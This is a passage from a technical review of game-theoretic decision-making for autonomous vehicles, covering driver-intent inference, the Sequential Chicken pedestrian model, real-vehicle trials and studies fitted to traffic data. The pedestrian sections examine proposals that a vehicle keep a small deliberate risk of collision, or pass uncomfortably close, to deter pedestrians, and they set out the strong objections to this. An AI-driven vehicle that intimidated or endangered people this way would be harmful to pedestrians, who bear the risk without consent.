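Here b(k) is the planner's belief that the driver is level-k, u is the observed action and x is the situation. The probabilities P(u | x, k) come from a noisily rational version of each level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level-1 driver brakes at 80 per cent of steps and a level-2 driver at 20 per cent, and that the planner starts by giving the two levels equal probability. If the driver brakes once, the probability of level-1 rises to 80 per cent. The driver has to brake at four steps in a row for it to pass 99 per cent, which is roughly the probability the AV needs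 before it should go, according to the matrix.

Li and colleagues also had the planner use its belief to average its expected reward over every level the driver might have. This follows the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of assuming that everyone is exactly one level below. The planner must also keep the predicted probability of staying safe throughout the planning period above a set limit. If its belief were split 51 to 49 between two levels, a planner that averages over both would wait. The researchers rejected planning for the worst thing the other driver could do, the simplest safe alternative, because it makes the AV too cautious.

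Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the models on the planner's list. So a driver who slows down to read a street sign, without having seen the AV, looks to the planner like a level-1 driver who is about to yield. The safety limit does not help, because the planner calculates it from the same mistaken belief. One response is a separate safety monitor that tracks how well the model fits the driver.

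### Tests against simulated and real people

The 2018 roundabout planner succeeded in 93.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated encounters with drivers of the two types it models. An encounter was a success if both cars reached their exits without colliding, getting stuck in a deadlock or leaving their part of the road. Tian and colleagues then had seven people control the other car with a keyboard, ten times each. The planner failed in eight of these 70 encounters, a success rate of 88.6 per cent. At the earlier failure rate, it would have failed in four or five, so the difference may be chance. The researchers also suggest that people drove more aggressively than usual because nothing was at stake.

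The 2019 study compared its adaptive planner with a simple rule of giving way to any conflicting car within 14 metres. In a simulated Los Angeles neighbourhood with four junctions, the adaptive planner did better overall. The AV following the simple rule had fewer collisions in very dense traffic than in moderate traffic, but only because it kept yielding and often failed to get through. Its caution also caused a crash when it stopped inside a roundabout for a car still some way off, and another driver, who had expected it to continue, hit it.

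Tian and colleagues then varied the yielding distance. The AV performed worst at distances between 7.5 and 11 metres, whether the surrounding drivers were cautious, aggressive or mixed. In this range, it is too hesitant for cautious drivers and too assertive for aggressive ones, so making an assertive AV slightly more cautious can make it less safe.

The simulated drivers in both studies came from the same level-1 and level-2 models that the planner used to interpret them. Such a test shows whether the planner can tell the two types apart, but not whether real drivers fit either type. Unrealistic traffic can also make a planner look safer than it is. In the motorway study, Li and colleagues tested two other planners in traffic consisting only of level-0 cars, which never change lanes, and no car entered the safety zone under either planner.

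### When the AV does not know who leads

A Stackelberg planner has to identify which driver is the leader. The motorway study included a planner that always treated the AV as leader and the two cars behind it as followers, but the drivers of those cars may not see themselves as followers. On a slip road, the AV has to estimate whether a driver will yield before the AV's lane runs out. Lin and Tian report that researchers often model such merges as Stackelberg games or as Bayesian games, in which players are unsure of each other's type.

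A planner can also treat the other driver's role as unknown and estimate it the same way it estimates a reasoning level. A leader goes and expects the AV to adjust, while a follower waits to see what the AV does. If the AV misjudges the role, both vehicles may lead and collide, or both may follow and wait for each other. Misjudging a level has much the same consequences.

When the AV stops, a follower responds by taking the space, but a level-1 driver in the matrix still expects the AV to go and keeps waiting. If the planner's only information is that the other driver is either a leader or a follower, going is worthwhile only if the probability of facing a leader is below about 2 per cent, the same threshold as for the Stackelberg planner. The AV can gather evidence by starting to move while it still has room to stop, since a follower should slow down and a leader should not.

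### Social value orientation

Levels and roles describe what drivers expect of each other. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated how much a driver cares about the other person. They borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which expresses this as an angle φ:

g = cos(φ) · r_self + sin(φ) · r_other

The driver's utility g is a weighted sum of the driver's own reward and the other person's, with the weights set by an angle. At 0°, the driver is egoistic and cares only about their own reward. At 45°, the driver is prosocial and values both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and considers only the other person's. At −45°, the driver is competitive and wants a larger reward than the other person. In psychological studies, about half of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent are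 individualistic.

In the game of chicken, if the AV waits, the other driver's utility is 2cos(φ) for going and cos(φ) + sin(φ) for waiting. The driver therefore goes if φ is below 45° and waits if it is above. Two drivers with angles above 45° would each wait for the other indefinitely.

Taken literally, the formula makes a competitive driver prefer a crash to yielding. If the AV goes and the driver yields, the driver's utility is about −1.4, because the AV gains 2. If both go, the driver's utility is 0, because both lose 100 and the losses cancel out. Schwarting and colleagues impose safety as a separate constraint on the vehicles' movements, so it does not depend on the angle alone.

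The planner estimates the angle during the encounter:

1. For each candidate angle, it solves a driving game for a Nash equilibrium and predicts the other car's path. The underlying rewards come from recorded human driving, through inverse reinforcement learning.
2. It compares each predicted path with the path the car has taken so far. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
3. It uses the most likely angle to predict what the car will do next, and repeats the process as the car moves.

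Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. They measured error relative to a model that predicted each car's behavior without using game theory.

| Prediction model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| No game | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

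The headline 25 per cent reduction in error compares the last row with the first. About half of that reduction came from replacing the assumption that drivers are egoistic with the best fixed angle, and just over a quarter came from updating the angle as the merge progressed. The 25 per cent figure measures squared error, so the typical error in distance fell by only about 13 per cent.

Merging drivers appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged alongside. This may reflect their situation more than their character, since someone who has to change lanes cannot let every car pass. An angle estimated during a merge may therefore poorly predict how the same person will behave at the next junction.

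### Acting to find out

Planners can also act to learn about a driver, like the Stackelberg planner that nudged towards the next lane. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) combined this with level-k reasoning. Its planner estimates a driver's level and how reliably the driver chooses the better action. It searches sequences of moves and gives extra reward to those that should reduce its uncertainty. One available move is to shift half a metre towards the target lane without committing to the lane change.

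In the first test, simulated drivers followed the level-k model. With one other driver and one second to plan, the planner favoured the correct level in 85 per cent of runs, compared with 80.5 per cent without the learning reward. Guessing would have been right half the time, since there were only two levels.

In the second test, the AV started from rest and had to move into a lane of slow traffic before reaching a stopped vehicle. The other cars followed a standard car-following formula instead of the level-k model, and in half the runs they yielded when the AV came close. This makes it a fairer test than one in which the planner meets its own model. Dai and colleagues ran 50 trials each with one, two and six other cars. The comparison planner, NNMPC, predicted other cars' paths with a neural network and did not signal its intentions. The table adds up the trials:

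| Planner | Average time to merge | Collisions in 150 runs | Failures to merge in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the learning reward | 5.5 to 10.2 seconds | 7 | 4 |
| Without the learning reward | 7.0 to 12.6 seconds | 15 | 11 |
| NNMPC | 20.1 to 31.5 seconds | 3 | 8 |

The learning reward made merging faster and roughly halved the number of collisions. The more cautious NNMPC had even fewer collisions, but it took about three times as long and failed to merge eight times, all in the densest traffic. There were so few collisions that the safety ranking is uncertain. Even so, seven collisions in 150 low-speed merges is far too many for a real road. Dai and colleagues suggest adding an explicit limit on risk, or a lower-level controller that avoids collisions.

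### Where the reasoning about reasoning stops

These planners use a simple theory of mind because they infer a driver's expectations or concern for others from the driver's movements, whereas a planner that only extrapolates a car's speed infers neither.

A level-1 driver has a belief about what the AV will do, and a level-2 driver has a belief about what the AV believes the driver will do. This nesting of beliefs could continue forever, but the planners described here stop at level 2. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which players above level 2 were very rare. Each extra level also adds computation, because the planner must first work out the level below for every other vehicle. In the game of chicken, levels above 2 only repeat the choices of levels 1 and 2.

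Equilibrium models, such as the one by Schwarting and colleagues, avoid the chain of predictions about each other's predictions by assuming that everyone correctly expects what the others will do. However, the planner and the driver may still expect different equilibria.

All these planners learn about the driver without modeling how the driver learns about them, which is a more important omission than level 3. Dai and colleagues assume that a driver's level and reliability stay fixed throughout the merge. A real driver may edge forward to find out whether the AV will give way. The planner may classify this as level-2 behaviour and yield, and the driver then learns that edging forward works. Sagheb's participants, who met the same car 36 times, adapted to it in this way. To anticipate such learning, a planner would have to model how its own actions change the driver's beliefs about it, which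 is much harder to compute in the fraction of a second available.

### Language models that infer intent

A level or an angle reduces a driver to one number. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Llama 3 to interpret a richer description of the situation. The system describes the vehicles, what each is doing and which of them are in conflict. A conventional choice model then gives each manoeuvre a probability. Llama 3 receives this description, the probabilities and anything the passenger or other road users have communicated, and recommends a manoeuvre.

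In one example prompt, the language model has to weigh the choice model's probabilities, 0.48 for slowing down and 0.32 for accelerating, against the passenger's statement that they are in a hurry. If the language model's confidence in its estimate of someone's intent is below 0.7, the system does not use that estimate in its main decision. The car also displays its decision to other drivers in words, for example that it is slowing down and they should go ahead.

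Dong and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator, where the AV turned left across the path of a human-driven car. They compared it with a car-following model and a game-theoretic planner, with 30 runs at each of three starting speeds. The new system had the highest average speed. At the two higher starting speeds, it also resolved conflicts about 35 per cent faster than the car-following model and 10 per cent faster than the game-theoretic planner. In a separate merging test, its speed was similar to the game-theoretic planner's.

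The same person drove the other car in every run of the left-turn test, so the results may reflect one driver's habits. The system also told that driver what it was going to do, which could explain some of the improvement even if the language model was no better at inferring intent.

In another test, 22 volunteers took part in 44 encounters in which one driver had to judge whether a person or the system was controlling the other car. They were right 57 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing given so few encounters. They rated the system's driving 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for human drivers, though a system that drives naturally can still infer another driver's intentions incorrectly.

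The language model's slow response is a more immediate obstacle. It took an average of 3.88 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the 2018 roundabout planner. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 39 metres in that time, and the cars in the left-turn test started about 40 metres from the centre of the junction. Dong and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept.

The system also gives people a reason to mislead it. It gives more weight to the purpose of a journey than to a driver's style or current movement, and it accepts other road users' statements as evidence of that purpose. If claiming an emergency makes the AV more likely to yield, drivers who are just impatient can make the same claim without penalty.

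## How can a vehicle negotiate a crossing with a pedestrian?

The planners in the previous section estimate what another person expects or wants, but this is of little use if the AV stops for every pedestrian. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018) worked out what a vehicle and a pedestrian should each do if neither has to give way. Their model, Sequential Chicken, turns the game of chicken into a series of small games, one for each moment as the two approach the same point.

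### Solving one turn by hand

The model divides each path into boxes, numbered by their distance from the collision point. On every turn, both players choose at the same time to move one box (slow) or two (fast). They cannot stop, swerve or signal, and each sees only where the other is. Soni and Fox (2026) put a version of the model on a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. In that version, the players crash if both are in box 0 or box 1 at the end of a turn. A single crash box would not work, because a fast player could jump over it. The model measures every penalty in seconds, so the penalty for a crash is the delay a person would accept to avoid one.

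Let v(y, x) be the two players' expected payoffs when the vehicle is y boxes away and the pedestrian x. It is the equilibrium value of this game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Vehicle fast** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Each cell holds the value of a later game, so the calculation starts from the possible endings and works backwards, as in the strategic planner by Fisac and colleagues.

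Suppose both players are three boxes away, a turn lasts one second and a crash costs C seconds. A slow turn costs half a second, the time it takes to cover the missed box at full speed. If both go fast, both land in box 1 and crash. If both go slow, they reach box 2, and every move from there puts both in box 0 or 1, so they crash one turn later. If only one slows, the other gets through first and nobody is hurt. With C = 3, the payoffs are:

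| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | −3.5, −3.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| **Vehicle fast** | 0, −0.5 | −3, −3 |

As in the single-turn game of chicken, the players have no way to agree on who should slow, so the model uses the mixed equilibrium. If the vehicle slows with probability p, the pedestrian expects to lose 0.5 + pC by slowing and (1 − p)C by going fast. The two are equal when

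p = 1/2 − 1/(4C)

The chance of slowing is 25 per cent if a crash counts as a loss of one second, 42 per cent if it counts as three and 49.75 per cent if it counts as 100. It never reaches one half, however bad a crash would be, because both slowing is no safer here than both going. Similarly, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) argue in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous in real life as two dominant ones, because they get closer while each keeps trying to yield.

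With C = 3, each player expects to lose 1.75 seconds from this position. That figure goes into the games one and two turns earlier, and so on back up the road. Repeating the calculation gives the following chances of slowing when both players are equally far away. (The table leaves out even distances, where a player who yields has to slow twice to avoid the crash boxes.)

| Boxes to the collision point | Crash costs 3 seconds | Crash costs 100 seconds |
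|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 27% |
| 11 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 26% | 59% |
| 5 | 37% | 59% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |

A higher crash penalty mainly makes the players slow down earlier. If they start 11 boxes away, they crash in about 9 per cent of encounters when the penalty is 3 seconds and in about 1 per cent when it is 100 seconds.

### Why the threat cannot be zero

A vehicle that always slows loses every encounter, just as it would in a single-turn game. Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal, the best strategies for both sides must include some chance of a collision. That chance makes the vehicle's threat credible and gives pedestrians a reason to yield.

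The chance of a crash can be small. When the players start far enough apart, neither expects to lose more than about a second overall. If a crash counts as a loss of a million seconds, it can therefore happen at most about once in a million evenly matched encounters. That is rare for one vehicle, but a large fleet could have a million such encounters in a short time.

Part of this risk comes from the rule that nobody can stop, which is needed to make every game end. A vehicle with brakes could stop at box 2 instead of driving on into a certain crash. But it would still need a threat, because pedestrians would learn to rely on it braking.

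The assumption that both players know each other's strategy is weaker. Pedestrians only need to doubt that the vehicle will stop, and that doubt doesn't require a policy of occasionally hitting people. In the first section's payoff matrix, a one-in-fifty chance that the car had not noticed the pedestrian was enough to make waiting the better choice. Fox and colleagues also suggested that other forms of signalling could reduce the chance of a collision.

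The basic model treats a crash as equally bad for both players, although a pedestrian has far more to lose. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, report that when the harm is unequal, the weaker player yields more often. They add that this could make it rational for an impatient driver to buy a heavy car, at least until other drivers do the same. Soni and Fox instead say that the car yields less and the pedestrian yields as often as before.

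The mixed equilibrium above agrees with neither account. As in the first section's example of a more vulnerable pedestrian, each side's chance of yielding depends on the other side's crash penalty. Raising the pedestrian's penalty from 3 seconds to 100 therefore makes the vehicle slow more often, 50 per cent of the time instead of 42. Who gives way in an unequal game depends on the model's method of selecting an equilibrium, which a designer would have to settle before using the model on a road.

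### From board games to virtual reality

The model does not specify how much players value avoiding a crash, so Camara, Fox and colleagues tried to infer this from behaviour. In the board-game study, 16 people in pairs moved pieces towards a crossing, each secretly choosing a card marked 1 or 2. They played three games as if commuting to work, then three for chocolate. Whoever crossed first won two pieces of chocolate and the other player won one, but neither won any if they collided. They collided more often when playing for chocolate. In both versions, the model fitted the players' behaviour best when avoiding a crash had no value.

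Later in 2018, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had 18 people play the game by walking on a floor grid, still using cards (*Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*). The participants treated a crash as being as bad as a delay of two-thirds of a turn, and 11 per cent of their actions departed from the model's best strategy. In 2020, Camara, Cosar and colleagues let pairs walk naturally, but only 14 of the games gave usable tracks (*Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*). These participants treated a crash as being as bad as a delay of about half a turn, but a turn lasted just 0.09 seconds.

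Nobody would accept a collision with a car to save a second, but the researchers suggested that volunteers in the laboratory felt safe, treated the task as a race and minded bumping into each other less than hitting a stranger or a vehicle. They moved to virtual reality, where a collision could look real without hurting anyone. In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (2019), Camara, Dickinson and colleagues asked 11 people to cross a virtual road as a car approached at 30 km/h and never slowed below 15 km/h. Most people stopped soon after seeing the car.

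| Test | Implied cost of a crash |
|---|---|
| Board game | None |
| Walking with cards | About 1.3 seconds |
| Walking naturally | About 0.05 seconds |
| Virtual reality, 2019 analysis | About 0.15 seconds |
| Virtual reality, 2021 analysis | Too high to measure |

The last two rows apparently describe the same 55 encounters. The first analysis found that people valued avoiding a crash about eight times as much as saving one turn of 0.02 seconds. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, fitted a crash cost of 330 and a time value of zero, so no time saving would be worth a crash. They acknowledged that the data might not distinguish 330 from infinity. The two papers also give different counts of how many times people crossed before the car, nine in one and six in the other.

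People were clearly more cautious in virtual reality than in the board game, but the numbers vary too much to use in a vehicle. Camara and Fox's review even gives about 3 seconds for the walking pairs, which matches neither walking study.

Participants' behaviour in the headset was easier to interpret than the fitted costs. In a later experiment with a small vehicle on a park path, people crossed first in 34 per cent of encounters, compared with 9 to 11 per cent in the two road experiments. Camara and colleagues attribute the increase to the small vehicle's lower minimum speed (4 km/h rather than 15 km/h), although the setting had also changed.

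### The first test on a real vehicle

Soni and Fox ran the first test with a physical AV. They used OpenPodcar2, a small open-source vehicle that carries one passenger, and capped its speed at 0.2 metres per second. To slow down by a similar ratio, the 27 volunteers were told to take small steps, with one foot on every floor tile. Each volunteer crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times.

The vehicle negotiated as follows:

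1. A camera tracked the pedestrian, and the controller extended their current path in a straight line to find where it crossed the vehicle's.
2. If one side would be clear before the other arrived, the vehicle drove on at full speed.
3. Otherwise the controller converted both distances into boxes, looked up the equilibrium strategy and drew "fast" or "slow" at random with the probabilities it gave. Slow meant half speed.
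4. It repeated this every half second, without using any record of what the pedestrian had done before.

The controller treated a crash as being as bad as losing 100 seconds. Soni and Fox had to remove pedestrians from the images used by the vehicle's ordinary obstacle-avoidance software so that the vehicle could play the game. A passenger held down a switch throughout and could cut the motors by releasing it. The volunteers knew that if they were in danger, the passenger would stop the run and they would count as "dead" and fail that crossing.

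The tracking system recorded 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, where the pedestrian and vehicle were due to arrive at about the same time. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57 per cent of these. That figure is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split.

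The timing of yielding is more informative. Pedestrians slowed immediately in 26 per cent of the conflict states. The cumulative chance that they had yielded rose from almost zero at 4 metres to near certainty close to the vehicle, and the model fitted this curve well when the penalty for a crash was set at 3 seconds. Anyone who grows more cautious as a vehicle gets nearer would produce a similar curve, so the good fit does not show that people were calculating equilibria. Soni and Fox accept that other models might fit better, and they chose the box sizes by hand.

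Within a metre of the collision point, the model predicted that pedestrians would slow about half the time, as in the game worked out above, but almost all of them slowed. Real pedestrians can stop, which the model does not allow. Soni and Fox consider the error unimportant in practice because pedestrians rarely got that close without yielding. But these states matter most for safety, and a vehicle using the model would wrongly predict that pedestrians keep walking about half the time.

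The vehicle hit nobody, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved later said they had been deliberately testing the person with the switch and would have been less aggressive if there had been no switch.

### What does a cost of 3 seconds measure?

Soni and Fox expected avoiding a real collision to be worth something like millions of seconds. One of their explanations is that the volunteers were avoiding discomfort instead of injury. The model applies the crash penalty whenever both players are in the crash boxes, which includes a near touch, and 3 seconds is a believable value for avoiding an unpleasantly close pass. The other is that the volunteers knew they were safe, because the vehicle moved at a seventh of walking speed and somebody was ready to stop it. Soni and Fox favour discomfort in their abstract but confidence in the operator in their conclusion.

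The evidence for artificial safety is stronger than the evidence for discomfort. Three volunteers said the switch had changed their behaviour, whereas nobody measured discomfort. The earlier laboratory games also produced very low crash costs, including the board game, where no one's personal space was at stake. Discomfort may still have contributed, because some volunteers seemed to freeze when the vehicle came close. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the operator and varying how close the vehicle comes, or by keeping the distance fixed and varying how much protection people believe they have.

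The fitted value of 3 seconds may also not measure how much the volunteers wanted to avoid a crash. The vehicle's strategy was designed to make a pedestrian indifferent between slowing and going fast if they considered a crash as bad as losing 100 seconds. A pedestrian who considered a crash only as bad as losing 3 seconds, and who understood the strategy, should have gone fast every time. The volunteers often slowed, so either they did not know how the vehicle would behave or a crash mattered more to them than the fit implies. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and suggest modelling each side's uncertainty about how the other weighs a crash against lost time.

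### Discomfort as a substitute for danger

If pedestrians respond to discomfort, the vehicle might not need to risk hitting them. Camara and Fox propose that it drive uncomfortably close to people who push in front of it, replacing the rare, severe penalty of a collision with a mild, frequent one. The idea draws on proxemics, the study of how much space people keep around themselves. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided that space into an intimate zone up to 0.45 metres, a personal zone up to 1.2 metres, a social zone up to 3.6 metres and a public zone beyond that.

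Suppose pushing in saves a pedestrian half a second. To deter it, the expected penalty must be at least as bad as a half-second delay. If a crash is as bad for the pedestrian as a delay of a million seconds, the vehicle has to hit at least one in two million people who push in. If a close pass is as bad as a 3-second delay, the vehicle has to pass close to at least one in six. Replacing the threat of a crash with the threat of a close pass therefore means regularly unsettling people, and it still cannot deter anyone who saves more than 3 seconds by going first.

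A close pass is also not clearly separate from a dangerous one. Camara and Fox define three zones for a pedestrian with a vehicle driving at them. In the crash zone, it is too late for either side to prevent a collision. In the trust zone, only the vehicle can prevent it, by braking. In the escape zone, the pedestrian can still get clear without its help. The boundaries are

d_crash = v₂t₂ + v₂²/(2μg)

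d_escape = v₂w/v₁

where v₂ is the vehicle's speed, t₂ its reaction time, w its width, μ the tyres' grip, g gravity and v₁ the pedestrian's speed. For a vehicle 1.8 metres wide travelling at 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a grip of 0.7, the crash zone is the nearest 2.8 metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second can get clear on their own only if the vehicle is more than 6.4 metres away.

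When the vehicle moves at walking speed, the trust zone matches Hall's social zone to within 4 per cent, and Camara and Fox equate the crash zone with personal space. By their account, a vehicle that drives straight at someone and enters that person's personal space can no longer stop in time. To keep the threat harmless, the vehicle would have to stay further out, pass to one side or move very slowly, any of which would probably make it less intimidating.

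Other research on robots and shared streets treats the same discomfort as something to prevent. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, a 2021 survey, describes planners that keep out of personal space or penalize intrusions into it. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) reports that a man was startled to find a vehicle close behind him, and recommends that AVs keep the distances people expect. The man had not known the vehicle was there, so he was not trying to take priority from it, and the threat of discomfort could not have influenced him.

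### The objection to threatening people

Camara and Fox make many of the arguments against their own model. Engineers have a professional duty to keep the public safe, and civilian systems that harm people on purpose have almost no precedent, even when the harm would benefit more people. If a vehicle kills someone because its programmers gave it a small chance of not yielding, a court might treat the death as premeditated, and so as murder rather than manslaughter. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in the UK, considered Sequential Chicken in its 2019 work on AVs.

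In the model's defence, human drivers already do something similar when they edge forward, keep their speed up or sound the horn to get pedestrians to move. A vehicle that never does so may leave its passengers stuck. But a driver who intimidates a pedestrian is responsible for that one decision, while a manufacturer would apply the same policy to everyone its vehicles meet. Pedestrians also bear the risk, without having agreed to it, so that passengers can save time.

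The legality of milder penalties is less clear. In 2021, Camara and colleagues wrote that replacing collisions with discomfort would let AVs operate within existing regulations. A year later, Camara and Fox called the legal status of even smaller penalties unclear, and compared them to Facebook's much-criticised experiment of showing users sad news without their consent. They also mention horns, jets of water and public shaming on video screens, and cite reports that Chinese authorities have used sprays and screens against jaywalkers. Each would also punish people who cross slowly because they are old, disabled or looking after a child, unless the vehicle could tell them apart from people pushing in.

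A threat of collision also conflicts with the safety monitor, the separate check that overrides the planner when a collision becomes possible. A working monitor would stop the vehicle before it could carry out the threat, and pedestrians who learned this would no longer believe the threat. In the 2026 experiment, the threat was safe to make only because the vehicle was extremely slow and a person could cut the power.

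## Do recorded drivers behave as the games assume?

The driving games described so far fix the order of play in advance, with either one driver leading or both choosing at once. Researchers have mostly tested planners based on these games with simulated drivers or small groups of volunteers. Two studies from 2026 instead used recordings of ordinary traffic. One measured which driver changes speed first, and the other fitted a complete driving game to vehicles at city junctions and checked its predictions on vehicles not used in the fitting.

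### Who changes speed first?

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, extracted 11,879 interactions between pairs of vehicles from six datasets covering motorways, city streets, junctions and roundabouts. In 6,313 of them one car followed another, in 3,296 one car merged into the other's lane, and in 2,270 their paths crossed or met from different directions. The method had four steps:

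1. Find two vehicles heading for the same stretch of road. In merges and crossings, they had to reach it within a second of each other.
2. Keep the pair only if at least one vehicle changed speed far more than it usually did when no other vehicle was involved.
3. Work out the speed each vehicle would have had on its route, allowing for bends and stop lines. A change begins when the actual speed differs from this by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 400 milliseconds.
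4. Compare the timing. If all the changes by both vehicles fall within 400 milliseconds, the interaction counts as simultaneous. If they are further apart, it counts as sequential.

Depending on the dataset and the type of interaction, 34 to 59 per cent of interactions were simultaneous and 34 to 55 per cent were sequential. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed speed. When paths crossed, 34 per cent of interactions were simultaneous in a dataset of German roundabouts and 55 per cent in nuPlan, a dataset of city driving, so the road layout did not determine whether an interaction was simultaneous either. With a wider tolerance, more interactions would count as simultaneous.

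Once one vehicle had moved first, the order was stable in 80 to 100 per cent of sequential interactions, though the 100 per cent figure comes from about six interactions. Li and colleagues take this stability as support for leader–follower models, but their definition makes it easy to achieve. An order counts as unstable only after two reversals, which require at least three separate changes of speed, and the typical interaction lasted only 2.2 to 3.5 seconds.

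They also checked whether the second vehicle reacted to the first. Averaged over the datasets, it showed a measurable response in only about 41 per cent of the pairs they could assess. In the other 59 per cent, it was already changing speed before the first vehicle began to do so. The calculation leaves out vehicles that did not react within two seconds, so 41 per cent is not the share of drivers who respond.

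The figure may also be low partly because the method counts responses separately in each direction, from A to B and from B to A. If the total includes both directions, an exchange in which A slows and B reacts adds one response (B reacting to A) and one case of "already changing" (A, who changed before B did). The figure would then be about 50 per cent even if the second driver always reacted.

About 64 per cent of the detected responses came within 400 milliseconds, which is very fast for someone who has to notice another car slowing and then move a foot to the brake. Many of these drivers were probably acting on something that they and the other driver had both seen earlier, such as the closing gap between their cars or a queue ahead.

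### What the order of braking leaves open

Suppose car A approaches a junction at a steady speed and car B slows down. B's driver may be a follower responding to A's commitment, a level-1 driver who expected A to go whatever happened, someone who cares about A's delay, or someone slowing for a reason unrelated to A. The recording would look the same in all four cases.

The first vehicle to change speed may not be the leader, either. A driver can commit to going ahead by holding a steady speed, which the method doesn't detect as a change. If A speeds up only after B has slowed, the method records B as moving first, even though B gave way.

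In game theory, however, two players move "simultaneously" if each chooses without seeing the other's choice, even if they act several seconds apart. Two drivers who brake within the same 400 milliseconds may have been watching each other for some time. Li and colleagues accept that timing does not establish what drivers knew or wanted, or which strategy they followed. To find out whether B slowed because of A, a researcher would have to change A's behaviour and keep everything else the same, which a recording does not allow.

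The measurements are evidence against building a single order of play into every planner. A planner that always treats the other driver as a follower, or always assumes that both sides choose at the same time, will face many interactions that do not fit its model.

### A game fitted to 819 vehicles

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, tested a game by how well it predicts movement. In a differential game, players choose continuous motion, here steering and acceleration, instead of picking "go" or "yield". Who passes first then follows from the solution. Each driver i minimises a cost

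J_i = ψ_i(X_i(T)) + ∫ L_i(X_i(t), X_−i(t − τ), U_i(t), t) dt

where X_i is the driver's own position, heading and speed, U_i is the driver's steering and acceleration, and X_−i describes the other vehicles. The driver sees them with a delay of τ seconds. The term ψ_i penalises ending up in the wrong place at time T. The running cost L_i penalises driving at the wrong speed, leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, following too closely, heading for a conflict and touching another vehicle. The solver looks for a Nash equilibrium, which the researchers use as a way of computing how a conflict resolves. They do not claim that drivers solve games.

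One study fitted a game with ten parameters per vehicle to 819 vehicles recorded in the evening rush hour at four junctions in Washington, D.C. The fitted game reproduced the vehicles' positions with an average error of 1.00 metre. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator that moves vehicles by fixed rules, had an average error of 1.46 metres after the same fitting procedure. But this is an easy test, because the game had so many parameters to adjust and was given where each vehicle would end up.

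In a harder test, the models predicted the behavior of 96 vehicles not used in fitting, given only their starting conditions and routes. The researchers assigned each vehicle in the game the average parameters of drivers making the same kind of movement. They then repeated the test on the original 819 vehicles by cross-validation, predicting each tenth of the data from the other nine-tenths.

| Model | How it treats other drivers | Error, 96 held-out vehicles | Error, 819 vehicles, cross-validated |
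|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Everyone anticipates everyone else | 7.42 m | 7.45 m |
| No strategic coupling | Each driver reacts to fixed forecasts of the others | 7.79 m | 7.78 m |
| Cooperative | All drivers minimise their total cost | 7.91 m | 7.77 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Others continue at a constant speed | 8.03 m | 8.38 m |
| SUMO | Rules for following and giving way | 11.69 m | 11.06 m |

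The second row is the important comparison because it isolates the effect of strategic coupling. That version has the same costs and solver as the game, and differs only in that each driver plans around fixed forecasts of the others, much like a predict-then-plan AV. Coupling reduced the cross-validated error by 0.33 metres, or about 4 per cent. The reduction was 0.47 metres for vehicles close enough to another vehicle to interact and 0.07 metres for the rest, as the theory predicts. But about nine-tenths of the game's advantage over SUMO remains without the coupling.

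All the errors are large. At the average recorded speed of 3.2 metres per second, an error of 7.4 metres is more than two seconds of travel, easily enough to change who goes first. About 90 per cent of the squared error lay along the vehicle's path, so the models mostly got the timing wrong, partly because the recordings did not include the state of the traffic lights. When the models were also given each vehicle's final position, their errors fell to between 4.09 and 4.41 metres, with no significant difference between the five models.

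The fitted delay had a median of 1.31 seconds. If that is roughly right, few of the responses Li's team detected within 400 milliseconds can have been reactions to the other car's change of speed. However, adding the delay improved the fit to the original vehicles but did not significantly improve predictions for held-out ones, so the researchers set it to zero for those.

### Parameters that ordinary traffic cannot reveal

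A parameter is identifiable if we can use the data to tell its possible values apart. Khakpour and colleagues checked this for 120 vehicles. They set one parameter at a time to nine values, kept the others fixed, and solved the game again for each value. If the position error barely rose on either side of the fitted value, the parameter was not identifiable for that vehicle.

The recordings identified the weight on keeping to the preferred speed for every vehicle. The weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic, w_c, was unidentifiable for 71 per cent of the vehicles that had a crossing partner. Its place in the model explains why:

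conflict cost = (w_c / 6) · Σ exp(−d_σ² / 18), summed over σ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds

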